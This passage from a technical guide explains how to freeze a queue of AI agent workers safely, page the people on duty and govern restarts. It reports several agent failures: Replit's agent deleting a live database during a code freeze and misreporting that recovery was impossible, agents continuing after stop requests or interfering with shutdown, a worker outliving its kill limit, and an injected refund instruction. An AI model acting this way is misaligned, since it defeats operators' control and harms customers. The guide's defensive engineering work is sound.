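6. The supervisor withdraws the workers' passwords and access keys.
7. It stops child agents (agents that a worker has started) and scheduled tasks.
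8. It preserves the logs.

The freeze record is a short database entry with the word "frozen", the time, the reason and the part of the queue it covers. The queue, the gate and the task scheduler all read it before they act, so several of the later steps begin as soon as it exists. The record has to be on disk, because a setting in memory disappears when the machine restarts, and the queue would then resume without anyone deciding it should. It also must not expire. Leases and temporary settings usually have an expiry time, so a developer who stores the freeze with the same tools can easily create a freeze that ends automatically after an hour.

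Workers need read-only access to the record. A worker that could change it might treat the freeze as an obstacle to finishing its job and remove it. The supervisor needs permission to write "frozen", but changing the record back to "running" should require a different account.

### Leases and late writes

New jobs can still join a frozen queue and wait there. Jobs already in progress need more care because their leases will run out during the night, and the queue would normally make the jobs available again. A worker could then start on them as soon as the freeze ended, before anyone had checked which e-mails had already gone out. The queue should instead mark these jobs as interrupted and set them aside. It should also cancel any delayed retries.

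Some workers may still be running. A kill signal can fail, as it did with the coding agent that outlived its 90-minute limit, and the supervisor may not be able to reach a worker's machine at all. Fencing protects databases against such workers. Each lease carries a number, which rises by one with every lease the queue grants, and the worker attaches that number to everything it writes. The database keeps a minimum, m, and follows one rule:

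accept a write with lease number n only if n ≥ m

Suppose the last lease before the freeze was number 641. The supervisor sets m to 642, and the database then refuses writes under every lease granted so far. After somebody unfreezes the queue at 07:43, new leases start at 642 and their writes go through.

Fencing is most useful after the freeze has ended. Suppose a worker with lease 640 loses its network connection at 02:42 and gets it back at 07:50. By then the freeze record is set to "running" again, so checking only the record would let through changes that are five hours out of date. The database rejects them because 640 is below the minimum lease number it accepts. It can also keep a separate minimum for each job, which prevents a worker with an expired lease from overwriting its replacement's work.

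The database has to compare the numbers and make the change in a single operation. If it checks first and writes later, a freeze can happen in between. The AWS outage began with this kind of gap.

### Side effects, passwords and child agents

An outside e-mail service doesn't check the company's lease numbers, so the company needs its own program, a gate, that handles every outgoing request from the workers. During a freeze, the gate holds each request for later review and reports to the worker that the action did not take place. The supervisor also has to stop the company's mail server, which may still hold unsent messages from worker 5.

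Withdrawing passwords and keys protects against a worker that bypasses the gate, but it often takes effect late. Many services accept an access token until it expires, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. A worker could keep using an hour-long token until 03:43, or a five-minute token until 02:48. A database may also keep an existing connection open after its password changes, so the supervisor has to close the connections too. It is simpler to keep the passwords in the gate and never give them to the workers.

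Ending a worker doesn't always end the programs it started. The worker may have launched a child agent, left a script running in the background or scheduled a task for 04:00. If each worker runs in its own container, the supervisor can end everything in that container at once. Scheduled tasks are harder to find, so the scheduler should check the freeze record before it starts anything. The same check should apply to the scheduled "heartbeat" prompts that wake some agents, and to systems such as Kubernetes that restart containers automatically. Every worker should also check the record when it starts, in case something restarts it after a reboot.

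Logs should go to separate storage throughout the night, so that nobody has to start copying them during an emergency. Workers should be able to add to this storage but not edit or delete anything in it. Before the supervisor ends a process, it should save the process's temporary files and its list of open connections, which may be the only evidence of what the worker was doing at 02:43.

### If nobody can read the freeze record

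If a program can't read the freeze record, it must act as though the queue is frozen, whether the database is down, the reply is late, or the record is damaged or missing. If a missing record meant "running", deleting it would lift the freeze. The record should therefore always exist and be set to either "running" or "frozen".

The drawback of this rule is that a ten-minute database fault stops the queue for ten minutes. If the database comes back with an undamaged record marked "running", work can continue without waiting for a person. If the record is damaged and no reliable copy exists, the queue should stay frozen until a person has repaired the record.

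Programs sometimes keep a copy of a setting to avoid reading it each time. A gate that refreshes its copy every 30 seconds could let e-mails through for up to 30 seconds after the freeze. The overnight queue handles only 300 jobs a night, so the gate can easily read the record before every side effect.

### Stop functions in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks are ready-made toolkits for building the program around the model. Most of them have functions for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run, and a developer might hope to build a freeze from these. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether they prevent side effects. Khan argues that the names and documentation of these functions imply four promises:

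- Approval: while a run waits for a person's decision, none of the actions that need control takes place.
- Rejection: an action that the person rejects never takes place.
- Resuming: each action takes place at most once.
- Cancellation and timeout: once the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further action takes effect.

Khan tested six frameworks without using a language model. Each test was a very small program in which ordinary functions stood in for the agent's steps and an entry in a log stood in for the side effect. The log showed when the action took place, and how often. Khan decided what would count as a violation before running each test. None of the frameworks passed everything:

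| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Action ran twice on resume | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
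| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | No result | Yes | Yes, but the caller learned of the timeout only afterwards |

The approval problem arises when a framework runs two actions at the same time. Suppose a worker proposes a £40 refund, which needs approval, and an e-mail, which doesn't, telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The framework pauses the refund but sends the e-mail. If the operator then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told it is coming. A faster decision would not help, because the framework sends the e-mail before the operator can answer.

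To check that this wasn't specific to the test programs, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that were in the same step as the approval request, but on a separate branch, ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed behind the approval ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step.

The other failures have different causes. LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning, as its documentation describes, so anything the step did before it asked for approval happens twice. Three of the other frameworks save finished work and don't repeat it. Actions after a cancellation usually come from tools that run on a separate thread, because the framework stops waiting for the tool but doesn't stop it. The OpenAI framework avoids one version of the timeout problem by rejecting time limits on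 tools it can't interrupt.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, the system for long-running jobs. Temporal didn't repeat finished actions, but a parallel action still ran while the job waited for approval. Temporal delivers cancellations through heartbeats, so a tool that sent heartbeats stopped when cancelled, but one that sent none finished its action. None of this contradicts Temporal's documentation.

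### How often it happens with real models

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times on three tasks. The risky action took place during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

Khan chose the three tasks because they tend to make models propose a risky action and a harmless lookup in the same turn, so these rates don't describe everyday work. The test program ran the risky action in parallel with the approval pause instead of after it, so every such proposal became a leak. The 215 therefore measures how often the models proposed the combination. The random workflows showed that a developer can prevent a risky action from leaking by putting the approval directly before it.

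On ordinary tasks, it was rare for a model to combine a lookup with an action that needed control. Khan recorded GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. Neither model added a lookup in any of the 71 turns that contained such an action. Claude also never proposed more than one change at once in these turns, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 turns with such an action. This is more dangerous, because approving or rejecting one change doesn't stop the others.

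How often a model proposes several actions at once depends heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. Many real jobs have this form. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. An attacker can also cause a model to combine actions. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o proposed the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

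Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action that took place while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. The tests show that the frameworks allow such actions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often those actions harm anyone. The cancellation results matter more for a freeze, because all six frameworks let at least one kind of action take effect after a cancellation. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a cancelled run has stopped acting.

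### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each side effect may go ahead. Before an action, the program around the model sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action and a note of whether it needs approval. SoundGate then checks the following in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
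3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The program around the model performs an action only after it has been released. The framework may still run steps in parallel or let cancelled tools continue, but their actions wait at the gate or are refused. Lookups and other harmless steps skip the gate and continue as normal.

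SoundGate blocked every violation that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked with it in place. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. Khan also applied mathematical proofs and exhaustive checks to a model of the decision rules, but the proofs don't cover the surrounding software. All of this comes from a preprint by a single author, who both built and tested the gate.

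SoundGate's guarantee also requires every side effect to pass through it. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool's actions go out unchecked. Khan therefore recommends having the operating system block all network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it runs, so somebody notices. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

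Khan tested the complete network block with scripted plans, which need no connection to a model provider. An operator running real workers has to allow that connection, preferably through a relay that the supervisor can shut off.

For the key, Khan suggests either a name that the developer gives the action or a hash of the action's details. A hash works when the framework reruns the same code, but a name is safer when a second worker takes over, as the example of the two apologies showed.

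SoundGate's cancel command applies to only one run. A supervisor could cancel every open run in the queue, but this would be permanent, and the jobs would have to start again as new runs. A better way to freeze the queue is to add a check of the freeze record before the other five checks.

SoundGate follows the rule about unreadable records. It writes each decision to disk before confirming it. If a crash leaves the last entry incomplete, it skips that entry, since the decision was not yet confirmed, but if an earlier entry is damaged, it refuses to start. The workers' side must also follow the rule by treating an unreachable gate as a refusal. When Khan killed the gate mid-session, the next action didn't take place, and after a restart the gate still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash.

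### A freeze that was only an instruction

The best-known failure of a freeze by request happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

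This freeze existed only as text in the agent's record. The agent still had access to the live database, so its deletion command ran like any other valid command. Lemkin was using the agent himself at the time, but his presence didn't prevent the deletion. Read-only access during the freeze would have prevented it, however the agent interpreted its instructions. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

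### Do agents obey a request to stop?

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents stop when told to during a harmless job. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, a notice told it to stop, run no more commands and report back. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation, with 20 runs for each.

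None of the 40 agents stopped when asked to. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. The channel affected only whether they noticed the request. No agent mentioned it when it was in the command output, but all 20 that received it as a message did. Those 20 typically finished the work and then reported that somebody had asked them to stop.

Other models behave differently. In a later test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Munirathinam also cites a larger study by Schlatter and colleagues (2025), in which some models that were instructed to allow a shutdown still interfered with it in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish their task.

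Agents have good reason to ignore orders in command output, which could be prompt injections, so the result for the separate message is more worrying. However, the commands only read information, so finishing them may have seemed to carry little risk. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may respond better.

Munirathinam then put the stop into the program around the model. This program searched each tool result for the notice and ended the agent loop when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without one. When the agents had the choice, only 28 of 120 runs stopped. The program's result confirms that it worked with all six models, but it doesn't measure how the models behave, because the agent never gets another turn after the notice. For a real queue, the program should check the freeze record instead of searching for a phrase.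 Otherwise, anyone who could get the phrase into a web page or an e-mail could stop the workers.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with more favourable results. It tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated tasks, 67 of which are about interruption. In these 67, the agent receives a clear order to stop before a pending operation, for instance in a warehouse or a system that dispenses medication. A second model plays a user who presses the agent to continue, perhaps because the work is nearly done, but who may not claim that anyone has lifted the stop. The agent fails if it carries out the operation anyway, even if it politely acknowledged the order.

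Failure to stop was among the less common problems in the test. According to one of the four models that Jia and colleagues used as judges, agents failed to stop in 12.3% of these runs on average. Llama 3.3 70B failed in 91.0%, three of the tested models never failed, and the average without Llama 3.3 is about 5%. These figures depend on the judge. By the same judge's ratings, agents resisted or delayed correction in 84.7% of runs, but by the main judge's ratings, that problem was also among the less common ones.

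Even a 5% failure rate is too high for a freeze. If each of eight workers independently had a 5% chance of carrying on after being asked to stop, the chance that at least one would carry on would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Asking is still worthwhile if there is time, because a worker that obeys can finish its current edit and report what it has done. The supervisor should give workers perhaps 30 seconds to do this, with the gate already holding all side effects.

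### What a freeze cannot undo

A freeze does not affect anything that has already left the system. The e-mails that worker 5 sent between 02:40 and 02:43 are in customers' inboxes. If the gate has just released a payment and the bank hasn't answered yet, the payment may still go through. If a worker has copied customer data to an outside website, withdrawing the worker's password doesn't delete the copy.

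Some actions have several stages, and a freeze can fall between them. For example, a shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. If the freeze comes after the reservation, the customer can't use that money until somebody cancels the reservation or it expires. The gate can check each stage separately, as Khan proposes, but it can't reverse an earlier one. Similarly, if a worker has taken a website offline for a short repair, the freeze keeps it offline. Operators should identify such jobs in advance and give them a safe way to stop, such as a small program without a model that puts the old website back.

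Delaying outgoing messages makes more of the damage reversible. If the gate holds every e-mail for five minutes before sending it, all the wrong e-mails from 02:40 onwards are still waiting at 02:43. Customers who wrote in the middle of the night are unlikely to mind the delay. Payments can often wait a few minutes too, but security alerts shouldn't be delayed.

### Drills

An operator can't tell from the design alone whether a freeze works, because a single forgotten tool or scheduled task is enough to defeat it. A stand-down drill tests it by freezing a queue of harmless jobs and counting what still gets out. The jobs should send e-mails to addresses that the company controls and write to a test database. They should include the difficult cases, such as a slow tool on a separate thread, a child agent, a task scheduled for a few minutes later and two actions in the same turn. The drill could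 then go like this:

1. Let the jobs run and confirm that their e-mails and database writes arrive.
2. Freeze the queue while every worker is busy, and record the time of the last side effect.
3. Reboot the machines and check that the queue is still frozen.
4. Make the freeze record unreadable, then stop the gate, and check each time that no side effect gets through.
5. Disconnect one worker before the freeze, reconnect it after the queue is running again, and check that the database refuses its writes.
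6. Compare the logs with the messages that arrived, and check that no action took place twice.

Without the first step, a broken mail connection would look like a successful freeze. Khan took a similar precaution in one of the gate's tests, which first checked that the operating system was enforcing its restrictions.

If none of n independent test actions gets through the freeze, the true leak rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 10% after 30 actions and 1% after 300. But many leaks aren't random. A tool that bypasses the gate will do so every time, so trying every tool once is more useful than trying one tool 300 times.

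The operator should repeat the drill whenever the framework, the tools or the model changes. A framework update can change what happens when a task is cancelled, and a new model may propose several actions at once where the old one took them one at a time.

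## When should a person be paged, and what should the page say?

The freeze at 02:43 stops the wrong e-mails, but somebody still has to wake up to find the cause, warn the customers who received them and get the waiting jobs moving again. The page will work only if the person on duty still takes pages seriously, so the supervisor can't send one for everything that goes wrong.

### Pages, tickets and log lines

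A supervisor can report an event in three ways. A page interrupts a named person at any hour. A ticket goes on a list that somebody works through during office hours. A log line is a record that nobody has to read unless they are investigating something.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, recommends paging a person when the problem is urgent and new, the person can do something about it, and the response needs thought. Google advises against e-mail alerts as a middle option, because people rarely read them or act on them.

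A single restart fails these tests because the supervisor has already restarted the worker by the time the phone rings, leaving the person nothing to do. Google describes a similar problem from the early days of Gmail, when an alert went off each time the scheduling software dropped one of many thousands of small tasks. Engineers wrote a tool to nudge the scheduler, then argued about whether to automate the whole response, which some feared would delay a proper repair. Automatic restarts can also delay repairs, so the supervisor should log each one and open a ticket if they become more frequent.

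A freeze passes the tests. Another 30 jobs pile up every hour until someone acts, and finding the cause takes judgement. For the overnight queue, the rules could be:

| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| A worker hangs and a restart fixes it | Log line |
| The model provider is down for ten minutes | Log line |
| A job fails three times and goes to the dead-letter queue | Ticket |
| Restarts double from one week to the next | Ticket |
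| The supervisor freezes a worker, a kind of job or the whole queue | Page |

A page is hardest to justify when the supervisor has frozen only one worker, because the other seven can keep up until morning. But that worker has used up its restarts, so the automatic remedies have failed and the same fault may appear elsewhere. The operator could allow a slower response to such a page.

Google's *Being On-Call* also limits an engineer to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an average incident takes six hours, including the investigation, repair and write-up. It recommends that most shifts have no incidents.

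### Nine alerts a night

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 3 of the 300 overnight jobs get stuck, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 297. On average, it raises about 9 alerts a night, of which 2.7 are real and 5.9 are false, a precision of 31%.

If b is the share of jobs that wedge, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of healthy jobs that it wrongly flags, then

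precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Healthy jobs outnumber wedged ones by 99 to 1, so precision depends heavily on f, the fraction of healthy jobs that trigger false alarms. To reach 90% precision with the same catch rate, the detector would have to cut f from 2% to 0.1%.

A second signal is often an easier way to improve precision. Before raising an alert, the supervisor could check whether the program the worker is waiting for is still producing output. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real hangs and only 5% of the false alarms. The supervisor then raises 2.4 real alerts and 0.3 false ones a night, so almost nine in ten are real. But it catches 81% of the hangs instead of 90%.

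This works only if the two signals fail for different reasons. An overloaded test server could slow the worker and delay the program's output. If the check wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, precision would be only 45%.

The supervisor can also group alerts by cause. If five of the six false alarms come from one slow spell at the model provider, grouping them into one alert cuts the night's total from nine alerts to five, of which three are real. Google recommends aiming for one alert per incident. But grouping doesn't make the detector more accurate, and a worker that really hangs during the slow spell may go unnoticed in the group, so the supervisor should check every worker in the group again once the provider recovers.

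None of these nine alerts should wake anybody, because a restart fixes most hangs. Precision matters more for the detector that looks for harm, since its alarms freeze the queue and page someone. Suppose workers run about 9,000 jobs a month and do harm in one of them. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of jobs would cause about six false freezes a night, and one that wrongly flagged 0.1% would still cause about nine a month.

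The rules that trigger a freeze must therefore almost never do so by mistake on ordinary jobs. Comparing an e-mail's recipient with the address in the job comes close to meeting that standard. A vaguer sign, such as an unusual tone in one message, justifies holding that message and opening a ticket rather than triggering a freeze.

### What frequent alarms do to people

Hospitals have some of the best data on how people respond to repeated alarms. In one study, researchers filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses in a children's hospital. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond when there had been no earlier alarm and 10.7 minutes when there had been one. Response times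 also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift.

The nurses responded to a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, so they weren't simply ignoring alarms. They seem to have judged which alarms mattered, which was reasonable when fewer than one in 200 needed action. But this is dangerous because an important alarm may look like an unimportant one.

Repeated alerts seem especially likely to make people ignore alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians whose software reminded them about vaccines, tests and other routine care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no difference.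 The study found associations across clinicians and was not an experiment, but it supports grouping repeated alerts instead of sending each one.

Clear levels of urgency may help people keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. The median rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for the most severe alarms, and for about every 5 for the others.

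The equipment may explain part of that gap, since the less severe alarms could fall silent by themselves. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell how many alarms were false. In interviews, they found that nobody was clearly responsible for responding to an alarm. One doctor described colleagues who didn't react because they thought it was someone else's problem.

An engineer at home gets far fewer alerts than a nurse on a ward, so these rates won't carry over exactly. Freezes should still have their own ringtone, and each page should still go to one person instead of a group chat.

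### Who gets the page, and how

Google gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Many of its teams have a second engineer on duty, who may take the pages that the first one misses. The overnight queue could use a similar chain:

1. At 02:43, the supervisor calls the first person on duty and sends the same page through an app.
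2. If that person hasn't acknowledged it by 02:48, the supervisor calls the second person and keeps trying the first.
3. At 02:53, it calls a manager.
4. It then goes through the whole list every ten minutes until someone acknowledges the page.

Acknowledging a page means only that a named person has taken charge. If that person hasn't opened the incident record within 15 minutes, the supervisor should start calling again, because people fall back asleep.

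If nobody answers the page, the queue stays frozen. A timer that lifted the freeze after an hour would let work resume without anyone's approval, and whatever caused the original problem could also have stopped the page from getting through, as a network failure might.

Google calculates that a single site needs at least eight engineers to staff such a chain, with two on call around the clock and each engineer serving one week a month. A small company can have two teams cover for each other, but it will have to be especially strict about which problems warrant a page.

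The page must not depend on anything that may have failed or that the freeze has shut off:

- The workers: the supervisor can't rely on them to report their own failures.
- Their credentials: a page sent from the workers' e-mail account would never get past the freeze. Somebody who had stolen the workers' keys might also be able to acknowledge the page.
- Their model provider: if a model has to write the page, an outage at the provider blocks it.

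The supervisor should use ordinary code to fill in a fixed template, then send the page through a separate paging service with its own account. The outside service that checks on the supervisor also needs a way to reach the same people. A monthly test page will reveal expired accounts and old phone numbers. The test should count as successful only when someone acknowledges the page.

### The page for 02:43

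A person who has just woken up needs to know what the supervisor has stopped, what the workers had already done, what is still running, what the evidence is and what decision is needed. The details in this page are invented, like the rest of the example:

> QUEUE FROZEN 02:43. Worker 5 e-mailed the wrong customers.
>
> Stopped: new jobs on all eight workers, outgoing e-mails, payments.
>
> Already done: 4 e-mails went out between 02:40 and 02:43. We can't recall them.
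>
> Still running: worker 7 hasn't confirmed that it stopped. The gate is holding its e-mails and the database is rejecting its writes. New jobs are joining the queue at about 30 an hour.
>
> Evidence: none of the 4 recipients matches the address in the job. The cause is unknown. Worker 3 hung at 02:10, but we know of no link. The full list is in the incident record (login needed).
>
> Decision wanted: we need you to acknowledge by 02:48, then decide whether to warn the 4 customers tonight and whether to call in help. The queue stays frozen until you lift the freeze.

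The page lists the cause as unknown because a guess such as "probably a bad customer list" could lead a tired person to investigate the wrong thing. Google warns that engineers under stress tend to act from habit, for instance by assuming that a familiar alert has its usual cause.

The page also leaves out worker 5's own explanation, which might be false or repeat an attacker's text. The customers' addresses are behind a login because phones often display messages on a locked screen. The page has no button to lift the freeze, since a button would encourage hasty approval.

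### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight did not act on warnings and then made the problem worse when it tried to fix it. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

In the days before, Knight had installed new software on the eight computers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of them, so it still had an old, defective program called Power Peg. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

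When trading began, the eighth machine sent orders continuously because it no longer registered that it had already filled them. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up, but the monitoring program sent no alerts and didn't display the limits that Knight had exceeded.

Engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven machines that had been working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those machines too, which increased the losses.

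The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring the e-mails could have prevented the disaster. A page at 8:01 would have given staff 89 minutes to act before trading started, but only if it had explained the problem. A reader couldn't learn from "Power Peg disabled" that one machine had the wrong software and would trade without limit. Once trading had started, a page would not have been enough, because Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. It had no automatic way to halt the system and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it. An automatic freeze would have let the engineers test their theory about the seven machines without placing more orders.

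### Letting a model filter the alerts

A language model can read an alert, compare it with earlier ones and decide whether a person needs to see it. Lens Agents, a product whose agents check a company's computer systems and report problems, does this with every report. Lens' *Heartbeat Monitoring* describes three stages:

1. If the agent has found nothing to report, the system sends nothing.
2. If the report exactly matches the last one delivered, and that was within the past 24 hours, the system suppresses it.
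3. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, compares the report with the last one delivered and decides whether to deliver or suppress it.

Lens has some sensible safeguards. It delivers the report if the call to the model fails, and it records every report it suppresses. It also compares each report with the last one a person received, so small changes can add up until the model detects them. But users can't turn the filter off, and delivering reports after failed calls doesn't help when the call succeeds and the model gives the wrong answer.

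A report can also be unchanged and still urgent. If nobody has answered the page about worker 5, the situation at 02:53 is the same as at 02:43, and a filter that passes only new information would suppress the reminder. Lens built its filter for routine monitoring reports, and it would be a mistake to send escalation pages through a similar one.

The monitoring agent also skips its check if the organisation has exceeded its spending limit, and Lens doesn't count the skipped check as a failure. If the workers' spending counts toward the same limit, a looping worker could exceed it and so prevent the monitoring agent from reporting the loop.

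In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that a model filtering security alerts in a simulated company removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31–44% of the attacks it saw. If the same rates held for the overnight queue's hang alerts, the filter would let through 1.5 to 1.9 real alerts and 0.6 false ones a night. In the earlier example, the check on program output let through more real alerts and fewer false ones, though its error rates were invented.

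*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of agent on 1,247 alerts, letting them search a company's logs. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They often dismissed an alert because a search had returned nothing, even though they might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

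Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. These results are encouraging, but they designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

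Other results are more favourable to models. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 security alerts correctly, although in a second set it missed one of the five real ones. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that even experienced analysts detect only 85–90% of real incidents and correctly reject only 70–80% of false alarms. A good model filter may therefore do no worse than a tired person working through a long list of alerts.

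That is a reason to use models for long lists, but freezes shouldn't produce a long list. Canale's filter became much safer when a fixed rule sent high-risk alerts directly to people and the model judged only the rest. The overnight supervisor can likewise page someone for every freeze without going through a model, while a model may group tickets and suppress repeated reports. The operator should read a random sample of the suppressed items each week, because otherwise nobody will find out what the model misses.

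## Who may restart after a stop in machine safety, stock markets and AI law?

The person on duty learned from the 02:43 page that the queue would stay frozen until somebody lifted the freeze. Factories have followed similar rules for decades, with separate steps for ending a stop and restarting the machine. US stock exchanges resume trading at a set time. AI laws contain several duties to stop a system but almost no rules on who may restart it.

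### Emergency stops in EU law

Under the European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027, most machines need an emergency stop. This is usually a red button that stays down once somebody has pressed it. Restarting then takes two separate actions:

1. Somebody releases the button, for example by twisting it. Until then, the stop command stays in force.
2. Somebody starts the machine with its start control.

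Releasing the button must not restart the machine but "only permit restarting". The regulation gives no reason next to this rule, but its section on controls suggests one. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, a warning signal must give people time to leave. A worker who releases a button at one end of a long production line may not be able to see the other end, so if the release restarted the machine, it could start before anyone had checked the danger zone.

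A machine must also not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection fails or comes back, and the failure must not prevent it from carrying out a stop command already given.

However, EU law allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stoppage if this doesn't create a hazard. For example, a packing machine that ran out of boxes could resume when more arrive. The emergency-stop rule has no such exception, so somebody has to release the button even on a fully automatic machine.

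The regulation replaces *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which has nearly the same wording on emergency stops. It adds rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors. These rules come closer to the situation of an operator who gets paged at home. The regulation defines the supervisor of such a machine as a person, who may stop it, start it or move it to a safe position from a distance. The machine may accept these commands only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to run.

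### Lockout in US workplaces

A stop button isn't enough to protect a mechanic with an arm inside a machine, because a colleague who doesn't know about the repair could restart the machine. Under section 1910.147 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulations, the mechanic cuts off the machine's energy supply and puts a personal padlock on the switch. OSHA says this is to protect workers from injury by an unexpected start or a release of stored energy.

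Restarting the machine takes several steps:

1. Somebody inspects the work area, to make sure that no tools are left behind and that the machine is in one piece.
2. Somebody checks that everyone is clear of the machine.
3. Each worker removes their own lock.
4. Before the machine starts, somebody tells the affected employees that the locks are off.

The worker who applied a lock must be the one to remove it, because that worker knows best whether the job is finished. If several people are working on the machine, each adds a lock, and the machine can't start until the last one is off. A manager can't remove a lock just because production is running late.

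OSHA allows an exception when the worker isn't available, because otherwise a worker who went home with the key could keep a factory closed. The employer may then have the lock removed, but only under a written procedure on which it has trained its staff. The employer must verify that the worker isn't on the site, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and make sure they know the lock is gone before they resume work there.

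Lockout lets the person a mistaken restart would injure control when the machine restarts. A frozen queue has no exact equivalent, because the people at risk are mostly customers, who have no way to keep the queue frozen.

### Trading halts that end by the clock

US stock exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. If the index had closed at 6,000, the thresholds would be:

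| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. New York time. Nobody has to certify that the market is safe before it reopens. In March 2020, the exchanges halted trading on four days after the index fell 7%. They reopened each time, and the index didn't reach the 13% threshold on any of those days.

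Restarting trading on a timer is acceptable for reasons that don't apply to most broken machines. The exchanges know that widespread selling set off the halt. Investors use the 15 minutes to read the news and reconsider their orders, so the situation has changed by the end of the pause. The exchanges' computers are usually working normally, so there is usually no fault for an engineer to find. If prices continue to fall, trading stops again at the next threshold. A longer closure would also harm people who urgently need to sell.

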